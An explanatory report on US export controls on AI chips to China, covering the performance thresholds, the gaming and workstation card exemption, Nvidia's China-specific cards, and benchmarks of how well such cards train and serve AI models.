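# Gaming GPUs, third-country routes and the effectiveness of US chip export controls on China

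## What do the US controls restrict, and how do they measure a chip?

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get an export licence before they send the fastest processors to China, to certain other countries, or to companies with a Chinese parent. The controls date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and grants the licences. The rules cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users inside a foreign country. Shipping a server from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to Shenzhen can therefore break US law even if the server never enters the United States.

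The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the controls on military grounds. It argues in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design of weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. A member of Congress, commenting on the first version of the rules, passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. Both arguments depend on how much restricted computing power Chinese users have obtained despite the rules, and how much they have gone without because Washington or Beijing blocked it.

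### Training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Current AI models are neural networks, which consist mostly of tables of numbers called weights. Running a neural network means multiplying inputs by those weights and adding up the results. Graphics processors suit this work because drawing a video-game scene requires much the same parallel arithmetic, which is why gaming cards matter to a policy about military computing.

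Training sets a model's weights. The chips run text or images through the model, measure the error in its output, calculate how a small change to each weight would reduce that error, and adjust the weights accordingly. For a large language model, they repeat this over trillions of words. A single chip would take too long, so developers split the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Training speed therefore depends on the network between the chips as well as on how fast each chip calculates.

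Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a request. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for every token. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that became the industry's standard after 2022, can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for one user, however fast it does the arithmetic. Operators use the chip more efficiently by serving many users each time it reads the weights, but memory often remains the bottleneck. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model generates many attempts at a problem and the software then adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeeded, so much of the work is inference.

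### Why US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and other Asian firms build them into servers. A rule that stopped at the US border would miss most of this trade, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls some items made abroad. Under its *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under US jurisdiction if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. The clause about plants reaches furthest because advanced chip factories depend on American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, so it can cover chips that no American designed.

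The foreign direct product rule has several versions. In *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the technology used, the resulting product, and the destinations or users covered by each one. BIS applied the version for advanced computing to a wider group of countries in 2023, and that version now applies worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Once an item is under US jurisdiction, the exporter still has to work out whether a sale requires a licence, based on the item's classification, destination, use and user.

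### Total processing performance and performance density

The classification that matters most is 3A090, an entry on the Commerce Control List, which is BIS's catalogue of controlled goods. Companion entries cover the computers and other products that contain 3A090 chips. The entry rests on two measures, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formulas for both. Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure of speed:

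TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts each step as two operations. In practice, one can multiply the operations per second on the maker's datasheet by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the larger of the numbers being multiplied.

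TPP includes bit length because many chips trade precision for speed, doing about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length cancels this difference, so 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the rules use the highest value. Datasheets also tend to advertise a "sparse" rate, which a chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data, but the rules use the lower "dense" rate.

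The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At 16 bits it manages about 989 trillion, which leads to practically the same TPP.

Performance density is TPP divided by die area, the die being the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, which is measured in square millimetres. The H100's die covers about 814 square millimetres:

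Performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

BIS needs the second measure because manufacturers could easily evade a limit on speed alone. They could divide a fast design into several small chips, each under the limit, and the buyer could install more of them. Small, efficient chips score high on density even when their total speed is modest.

### The thresholds in 3A090

A chip falls under paragraph a or b of 3A090 if it meets any row of this table.

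| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

BIS introduced these limits in October 2023 and reprinted them in February 2025. The changes that Morrison Foerster lists in BIS's November 2026 rule do not include new thresholds. The H100's values are more than three times the limits of 4,800 and 5.92.

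Under paragraph b, the lighter tier, sellers of data-centre chips can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which lets them notify BIS instead of applying for a licence. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory when a manufacturer ships it separately. This stacked memory sits beside the processor in most AI chips, and China's own chipmakers need it too.

A little arithmetic shows how narrow the room below the limits is. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 escapes paragraph b only if its density is under 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Standard chipmaking equipment can print a single die of at most about 858. Just below 2,400 the density limit rises to 3.2, and a die of about 750 square millimetres is enough. Nvidia designed the H20, a compliant chip for the Chinese market, for exactly this spot: its TPP is about 2,370 and its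 density about 2.9. (Washington imposed a separate licence requirement on the H20 in 2025.)

The controls are much looser for gaming cards. A note to 3A090 exempts any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800, whatever its density. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, and its RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, use the same die design of about 294 square millimetres. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, which puts it in paragraph a. The RTX 4070 Ti is faster, with a TPP of about 2,570, but the note exempts it because Nvidia did not design or market it for data centres. A buyer who puts gaming cards in a server rack does not change the purpose for which they were designed and marketed. A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more loses the exemption, although its seller may still apply to use the notification route. Nvidia has made slower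 versions of its top gaming cards for China to stay below that limit.

The thresholds work only if a chip's stated specifications are accurate. Nvidia publishes its own, but a Chinese company that designs a chip and orders it from a foreign factory has a reason to understate the chip's performance. Since January 2025 BIS has therefore required a factory or packaging firm that exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process to presume that the chip is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. The buyer's word is not enough to rebut that presumption. The exporter can rebut it with a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or with an attestation from the factory itself or an approved packaging firm that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for designers in countries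 that face a licence requirement.

### H100-equivalents

Researchers estimating China's computing power have to add up chips of very different speeds. They commonly do this in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total processing speed. Measured by TPP, an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 (2,370 ÷ 15,800), so 100,000 H20s make about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

A total in H100-equivalents is best read as an upper limit on how much arithmetic the chips can do, because the unit leaves out memory and networking. For some purposes, this makes comparisons between chips badly misleading. The original H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, against 80 gigabytes and 3,350 gigabytes a second for the H100. When generating tokens for users, it can match or beat the H100, which counts for more than six times as much. The later H200 has the H100's arithmetic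 speed and 141 gigabytes of memory, but still counts as one H100. A thousand gaming cards without fast links between them also count the same as a data-centre cluster of equal peak speed, though the cluster is much better for training a large model.

### The chip, the destination and the parent company

A sale needs a licence when the chip falls under 3A090 and either the destination or the ownership of the user triggers the requirement.

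BIS sorts destination countries into groups. China, which here includes Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. In October 2023, BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for all 22 countries then in D:5 and for Macau. It also began to require licences for groups D:1 and D:4, which included much of the Middle East and Central Asia, but with a presumption of approval unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Singapore and Malaysia were in none of these groups, so until BIS added them in November 2026, a seller could in practice ship H100s to a locally owned company in either country without a licence.

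Under the headquarters test, a seller needs a licence for a delivery anywhere outside the United States if the user's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A delivery to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needs a licence even if the servers never leave Malaysia. When BIS introduced the test in 2023, it applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" of who the user was. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), that condition no longer applies to the chips in paragraph a, so an exporter can now break the rule without knowing who owns the customer.

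A data centre with a Malaysian owner could pass all three tests and then rent its chips to a Chinese AI developer. BIS moved to restrict this practice only in November 2026. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive listed US items without a licence, regardless of the results of the other tests.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022, and they took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October. The agency later defended its haste by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The first version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it both exceeded a speed limit and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia got around this by lowering the data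 exchange rate while keeping the chips' speed at AI arithmetic, and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800.

**In October 2023**, BIS dropped the data-exchange criterion and introduced the current thresholds, the wider list of countries and the headquarters test, all in force from 17 November. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, described the package as an effort to close loopholes in the first rule, and noted that it exempted consumer chips but required notification for a few high-end gaming chips. BIS also added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List.

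In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, BIS would presume approval for each country until its imports of controlled chips reached a set allocation, then refuse further applications. Eighteen allies and partners had an exception, small quantities could go almost anywhere, and arms-embargoed countries stayed under a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the weights of closed AI models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

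In **May 2025**, before most exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide licence requirement, so exporters asked whether the test had lapsed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered publicly a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May 2026. It confirmed that the test still applied, but allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

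Two other rules date from 2026. A January rule covers sales of the H200 to China, and the November rule covers remote access and shipments to Southeast Asia. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the agency had stopped treating as law eighteen months earlier.

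## Which gaming and workstation cards may be sold to China?

A seller can ship a gaming or workstation card to an ordinary Chinese buyer without a US export licence if the card is under two limits. Its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed, must be below 4,800, and since April 2025 its memory bandwidth must also be below about 1,400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's top gaming cards of the last two generations, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, exceed the TPP limit. Nvidia makes slower versions for China, marked with a D, whose TPP is one or two per cent below the limit.

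### How a data-centre rule reached a gaming card

The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, the month of the first controls. They did not cover it because a gaming card sends its data through an ordinary expansion slot, at roughly a tenth of the data-exchange rate that then brought a chip under 3A090. When BIS dropped the data-exchange criterion in October 2023, the 4090 was no longer exempt.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the 2023 rule, it promised an exemption for "chips for consumer applications". But the exemption, Note 2 to 3A090, has a total processing performance (TPP) limit of 4,800, which the RTX 4090 exceeded by about 10%.

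Nvidia told investors about the new restrictions in a securities filing, which PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* quoted as giving no assurance that Washington would grant exceptions or licences. A later filing said that the government had brought part of the rule into force at once, for products "designed or marketed for data centers". The 4090 was exempt only from this early start, and the restriction applied to it from 17 November, along with the rest of the rule. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 4090 might not be banned in China* mistakenly took the later filing to mean that the card had escaped the restrictions, and noted that its price in the region had meanwhile doubled or tripled.

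### The cards Nvidia made for China

Nvidia released a replacement, the RTX 4090 D, in January 2024. According to Evertiq's *Nvidia unveils sanctions-avoiding games GPU*, it had 14,592 cores (small arithmetic units that work in parallel), 11% fewer than the original, and sold for the same price. Having fewer cores also made it somewhat slower in games.

A year later, Nvidia was more selective with the RTX 5090 D, slowing only the circuits that multiply matrices, on which AI depends most. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* lists the same graphics speed and memory bandwidth for the 5090 D as for the 5090, but 29% less "AI performance".

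The TPP of each card follows from the AI speed that Nvidia advertises. That figure is a sparse rate, so it has to be halved to get the dense rate that the rules use, then multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia quotes 8-bit operations for the 4090 generation and 4-bit operations for the 5090 generation:

RTX 4090: 1,321 ÷ 2 × 8 ≈ 5,285

RTX 4090 D: 1,177 ÷ 2 × 8 ≈ 4,710

RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 ≈ 6,700

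RTX 5090 D and 5090 D V2: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

Measured by TPP, the 5090 is 27% faster than the 4090. The advertised figures suggest it is two and a half times as fast, mostly because the 5090's figure is for calculations on numbers with fewer bits.

| Gaming card | TPP | Against the 4,800 limit | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China without licence or notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
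| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 10% over | 24 | 1,008 | until November 2023 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,710 | 2% under | 24 | 1,008 | yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 40% over | 32 | 1,792 | never |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 1% under | 32 | 1,792 | until April 2025 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 1% under | 24 | 1,344 | yes |

All of the D cards depend on Note 2. The 5090 D's processor has a TPP of 4,750 and a die of about 750 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 6.3. A data-centre chip with those figures would fall under paragraph a of 3A090, the stricter tier. To sell the same die for data centres without a licence or notification, Nvidia would have to keep the TPP under 2,400. Designing and marketing the product for desktops therefore lets Nvidia freely sell a chip with about twice the TPP.

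### The notification exception

A gaming card over the limit may still be exported to China under the licence exception Notified Advanced Computing, which is open to chips of any speed that were not designed or marketed for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the exporter to send BIS the card's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet showing how the maker designed and marketed it at least 25 days before the first shipment. BIS then either confirms that the shipment can go ahead or tells the exporter to apply for a licence. One notification can cover repeated shipments to the same user, up to the stated quantity and value. Separate controls on military and other prohibited uses still apply.

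This procedure is poorly suited to cards sold in shops. Each notification may name only one end user, and a distributor cannot be a party to it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*. Gaming cards usually pass through distributors and retailers to buyers the exporter never meets. A company ordering 500 cards for one office could therefore meet the requirements far more easily than a shop selling to 500 gamers, even though the exemption was meant to protect gamers.

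There is no public count of how often exporters have used the exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not publish the notifications and has said that the law obliges it to withhold much of its licensing data. Nvidia had a slower card ready within about two months, which suggests that it did not see notification as a way to keep the 4090 in Chinese shops. CustomsMobile's *Part 740—License Exceptions* still listed the exception in March 2026.

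An RTX 4090 that entered China lawfully can be transferred to a new user there without notice to BIS, provided that other rules do not exclude that user. The notification duty applies to exports and reexports, and the companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, permits transfers inside China. This addresses a worry among Chinese owners in 2023, when TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China* suggested that they could no longer legally sell their cards.

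### The bandwidth limit of April 2025

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company by writing to it, without publishing a rule. Nvidia disclosed that it had received such a notice on 9 April 2025. The notice covered the H20, Nvidia's compliant data-centre chip, and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its rate of data exchange, or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The limit on TPP did not cover the H20's main strength, its fast memory.

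Intel sent its Chinese customers a similar message, according to press reports. It said a chip would need a licence if its memory bandwidth reached 1,400 gigabytes a second, its input and output bandwidth reached 1,100, or the two together reached 1,700. An expansion slot provides only about 128 gigabytes a second of input and output, counting both directions, so a graphics card would reach the memory limit before either of the others.

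The 5090 D, at 1,792 gigabytes a second, was well over. It disappeared from Chinese retailers, which Overclock3D's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 Leaks* attributed to the new US restrictions. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced it with the 5090 D V2. On the original card, 16 memory chips of 2 gigabytes each have their own channels to the processor. Nvidia disabled four channels on the V2, leaving 12 chips:

Memory: 12 × 2 = 24 gigabytes

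Bandwidth: 1,792 × 12 ÷ 16 = 1,344 gigabytes a second

Tom's Hardware's comparison shows that the AI speed stayed at 2,375 and the launch price at $2,299. The loss of memory was a side effect, since neither the TPP limit nor the reported terms of the letters restrict a card's memory capacity. Nvidia used that freedom in its workstation cards.

The letters seem to prevent sellers from using the notification route for the ordinary 5090, at least while they remain in force, because they are based on a concern about end use and a notification cannot override an end-use control. A seller would have to apply for a licence. Approval may have become more likely in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced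 chips already on sale in the United States. That description appears to include the 5090.

### Workstation cards

The same exemption covers workstation cards, because the only test in Note 2 is whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The note does not mention consumers.

Nvidia's standard RTX Pro 5000 complies with the limits. Its advertised AI speed of 2,064 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of about 4,130, and its bandwidth is 1,344 gigabytes a second. It comes with 48 or 72 gigabytes of memory, two or three times as much as the 5090 D V2. The faster RTX Pro 6000 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 8,000 and a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second.

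In 2025 Nvidia prepared a reduced version of the Pro 6000 for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, which it called fully compliant. Press reports gave its bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes a second. How the speed limit applies to this card is less clear, because Nvidia also sells a server edition of the Pro 6000. If BIS regarded the 6000D as a data-centre product, the lower ceiling of 2,400 would apply.

The RTX Pro 5500 followed in September 2026, without a press release. Lilly (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* that it has as many cores as the 5090 but 84 gigabytes of memory, with a bandwidth again of 1,398 gigabytes per second. One of Nvidia's partners lists a 416-bit memory connection, but Lilly suspected that it might be 448 bits wide. That width would fit 84 gigabytes evenly, with two 3-gigabyte chips on each of 14 channels. It would also mean the memory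 runs about 11% slower than on the 5090. By slowing the memory instead of removing most of it, Nvidia could meet the bandwidth limit and still offer three and a half times the capacity of the 5090 D V2.

Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* describes the card as fully compliant with the US restrictions. Its TPP would be about 6,700 at the 5090's full speed, so Nvidia must have slowed the AI arithmetic by more than a quarter, as it did for the 5090 D, unless it notifies BIS of each sale. The card's bandwidth is further evidence about the April 2025 letters, because seventeen months after them Nvidia was still designing a product to stay two gigabytes a second below the reported limit.

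China may still refuse cards that the US allows to be sold there. Peddie reported in *Second best not good enough says China* that Chinese customs began refusing the 5090 D V2 in May 2026.

### What people mean by "the loophole"

Critics of the controls often use the term "gaming-card loophole" for conduct with quite different legal standing. Someone in Shanghai who buys a 5090 D V2 to play games is acting within the rule, because Nvidia built the card to fit the limit BIS chose. An objection to that sale is an objection to the limit, which BIS could lower.

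Repurposing is harder to deal with. Weimob, a Chinese commerce and marketing software company, plans to buy about 5,000 Pro 5500s for a computing cluster and lease out spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). This is data-centre use in the ordinary sense, but under Note 2 the buyer's plans do not change the card's classification.

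Such a purchase might still be restricted under another control, even if the sale of each card may be lawful on its own. US rules require a licence for many less advanced chips if the seller knows that they are going into a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as a system with at least 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic (200 million billion operations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet. The 5090 performs about 105 trillion such operations a second, so about 1,900 cards would reach the threshold and 5,000 would be well above it. Whether the rule covers a given cluster depends on whether its machines form a single system, how tightly the owner packs them and what the seller knows.

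Smuggling means sending a restricted card, such as an ordinary 5090 or a Pro 6000, into China without the required licence or notification. It is illegal whether the card ends up with a student or in a data centre. Legality does not depend on the total computing power shipped, so taking a single 5090 into China can be illegal even though thousands of Pro 5500s may be shipped legally. A report of "Nvidia gaming cards" in a Chinese data centre is therefore not evidence of smuggling unless it identifies the model.

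BIS did little about repurposing in November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes the new remote-access controls as covering items classified under 3A090 and related entries. Cards that Note 2 removes from 3A090 therefore seem to fall outside the controls.

### Should consumer cards be exempt?

There is a strong practical argument for the exemption. Without it, the density test would cover mainstream gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 5070, which launched at $549, has a TPP of about 1,980 on a die of about 263 square millimetres. Its density of 7.5 would put it in paragraph a, in the same tier as the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to supervise retail sales to enormous numbers of people, and its one-user notification form suggests that its procedures are badly suited to that. BIS said in 2023 that it wanted to keep the expanded limits from covering more and more non-data-centre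 chips over time. Supporters add that gaming cards lack the fast links between chips that large training clusters need, so restricting them would bring little security gain.

Opponents can cite the Bureau of Industry and Security's own reasoning. The density test is meant to catch clusters of small chips, yet Note 2 waives it for desktop products. In its 2023 rule, the bureau also warned that a developer with enough money and staff could train large AI models even on the weaker data-centre chips of paragraph b, which starts at a TPP of 1,600, a third of what the exemption allows. A cluster of cards is less efficient without fast links, but that matters much less when each card can hold a whole model and answer requests by itself. An 84-gigabyte card can do this with far larger models than a 24-gigabyte one.

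The arguments for the exemption are much stronger for the 5070 than for the Pro 5500. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reports a list price of $17,999 for the Pro 5500, nine times the 5090's launch price, and a single company can order thousands. BIS could supervise such orders without affecting people who buy a graphics card in a shop, for instance by requiring notification above a certain quantity or memory size. In the 2023 rule, BIS invited suggestions for a more precise test of which chips to exempt, but three years later the exemption still depended on how the maker designs and markets the chip and on a TPP of 4,800.

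## What AI work can gaming and workstation cards do?

Gaming and workstation cards can run most openly published AI models, adapt medium-sized models to new tasks and train small ones from scratch. They do badly at training large models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, because the connections between cards are slow. How well a card replaces a data-centre chip therefore depends on the job at least as much as on the card's total processing performance (TPP).

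### Speed, memory and links

The table compares two cards with three data-centre chips. The ordinary RTX 5090 exceeds the US limits for China, while Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 5500 to fit under them. Nvidia publishes the 5090's specifications, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists those of the H20. The speed shown for the Pro 5500 is the most it could reach with a TPP below 4,800.

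| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link to other chips (GB/s, both directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 (PCIe) |
| RTX Pro 5500 | up to 300 | 84 | 1,398 | 128 (PCIe) |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 (NVLink) |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 (NVLink) |
| B300 | about 2,250 | 288 | 8,000 | 1,800 (NVLink) |

PCIe is the standard for a computer's expansion slots, and NVLink is Nvidia's faster direct connection between chips.

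Reading a prompt depends mainly on computing speed, because the chip processes many tokens together and uses each weight many times after fetching it. Writing the answer, one token at a time, depends more on memory bandwidth. Memory size determines how many chips a model needs, and the links between chips determine how well they work together. Training needs both high computing speed and good links.

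TPP overstates the 5090's value for training. By that measure the card is 42% as fast as an H100, but in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training it is only 21% as fast. The gap exists because Nvidia limits the 5090 to half speed when it adds up the products of its multiplications in a 32-bit running total, as Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Puro-2B*. Training usually requires a 32-bit total. Nvidia does not limit the RTX Pro 6000 this way. If it does not limit the Pro 5500 either, that card could train models faster than a 5090 despite its lower TPP.

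The 5090 does much better at 4 bits, performing 1,676 trillion operations a second. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits and performs 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

### Fitting a large model onto the cards

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is one of the largest open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 104 billion. On Pro 5500s, the arithmetic is:

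Memory needed: 2,800 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1,400 gigabytes

Cards needed: 1,400 ÷ 84 = 16.7, so 17 cards

Data read per token: 104 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 52 gigabytes

Ceiling for one user: 1,398 ÷ 52 ≈ 27 tokens a second

The ceiling assumes that each card holds consecutive layers and passes its result to the next card. Only one card then works on a given token at a time, so adding cards does not speed up a single answer.

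| Chip | Chips to hold K3 | Ceiling for one user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 44 | 34 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 17 | 27 |
| H20 | 15 | 77 |
| H100 | 18 | 64 |
| B300 | 5 | 154 |

An operator would need slightly fewer Pro 5500s than H100s because each Pro 5500 has more memory, but it produces tokens less than half as fast. The operator would need more chips than the table shows, since each conversation also takes up memory and servers usually hold eight chips. Three servers of Pro 5500s or one server of B300s would be enough.

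An operator can raise the maximum speed by splitting every layer across all the cards, so that they read their shares of the weights at the same time. With 17 Pro 5500s, the reading time per token would drop from 37 milliseconds to about 2.2. But the cards would then typically have to combine their results twice in each of K3's 93 layers, or 186 times per token. Luo and colleagues measured a delay of 14.3 microseconds for a transfer between two 5090s using Nvidia's standard driver. With that delay, the exchanges would add at least 2.7 milliseconds per token, which is more than the reading time.

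Smaller models avoid most of this trouble. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights and uses 13 billion per token, according to FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. At 4 bits it fits on two Pro 5500s or five 5090s. The two Pro 5500s could run it at no more than about 215 tokens a second. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro, which has 1.65 trillion weights according to Nvidia (2026), would need ten Pro 5500s.

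### Exchanging gradients

In a common form of training, each card works through its own share of the text and calculates gradients, which are the numbers that determine how much to change each weight. The cards must average their gradients before they change the weights. Suppose eight cards are training a model with 8 billion weights. At 16 bits, the gradients take up 16 gigabytes, and under the standard method each card has to send nearly twice that amount:

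Data sent by each card: 16 × 2 × 7 ÷ 8 = 28 gigabytes

Over NVLink: 28 ÷ 450 ≈ 0.06 seconds

Over PCIe in theory: 28 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.44 seconds

Over PCIe as measured: 28 ÷ 14.75 ≈ 1.9 seconds

The NVLink figure uses the one-way rate that *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) gives for the H100's generation. The last figure uses the rate that Luo and colleagues measured on eight 5090s with the standard driver. That measured rate is far below the theoretical one, largely because the driver does not allow direct transfers between gaming cards, so the data goes through the computer's main memory.

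A two-second exchange may not matter much if the cards calculate for much longer between exchanges. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a step of 500,000 tokens requires 2.4 × 10^16 operations. Eight 5090s, each performing 200 trillion operations a second, would finish in 15 seconds, and the exchange would add about 13%. With 80 cards, the calculation would take 1.5 seconds, but the exchange would still take about two. Software can carry out much of the exchange during the calculation, but the cards must still wait if the exchange takes longer. Developers can also lengthen the calculation by processing more text per step, though beyond some point the extra text improves the model less.

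The gap is narrower between servers, which NVLink usually does not connect. H100-class chips can typically each send about 50 gigabytes a second to other servers, while Luo and colleagues measured 8.87 gigabytes a second across three servers of 5090s.

Inference needs far less communication. When one card finishes its layers of Kimi K3, it sends the next card 7,168 numbers for each token, or about 14 kilobytes. Even at the slow measured rate, the 16 transfers needed to pass a token through 17 cards would together take about a quarter of a millisecond, compared with 37 milliseconds to read the weights. Transfers between servers would take somewhat longer.

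### Measured results: serving

Jiang, Fu and Yoneki (2026) compared 24 RTX 5090s with eight H100s in *BOute*. Each set cost about $21 an hour to rent. They measured the response time that 95% of requests stayed within. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, that time was 1.5 times as long on the H100s as on the 5090s. For the 70-billion-weight version, it was twice as long on the 5090s as on the H100s. The small model fits on a single 5090, so the 24 cards can answer requests independently. At 16 bits per weight, the large one takes up 140 gigabytes, so each copy would need at least five 5090s working together.

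Storing each weight in fewer bits lets a card hold larger models. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested models with 8 to 27 billion weights on recent gaming cards, including the 5090. Compared with 16-bit weights, Nvidia's 4-bit format delivered 1.6 times the throughput and used 41% less energy, but reduced quality by 2–4%.

A server's main memory can also hold model weights that do not fit on the cards. In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, on a server with two 5090s. They kept most of the weights in main memory and had the server's ordinary processors do part of the computation. The system processed prompts at 1,800 tokens a second and generated 28 tokens a second at 4 bits, or 21.5 at the model's original 8 bits. These speeds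 are comfortable for a few users, but the design does not suit a public service because each additional request draws on the same limited memory bandwidth.

### Measured results: fine-tuning and training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) introduces training software for gaming cards. On a workstation with four RTX 4090s, the software processed 7,800 tokens a second for a model with 14 billion weights and 3,400 for one with 32 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model on 100 million tokens would take less than four hours at that rate. Training it from scratch on 280 billion tokens, following the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, would take almost 14 months.

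Their results also show how much slow links between cards reduce speed. With Nvidia's standard communication library, the four 4090s processed only 4,300 tokens a second on the 14-billion-weight model. Schultheis and Alistarh reached 7,800 by rewriting how the cards exchange data. The same change raised the speed of four L40S professional cards, which can exchange data directly, only from 9,500 to 9,900.

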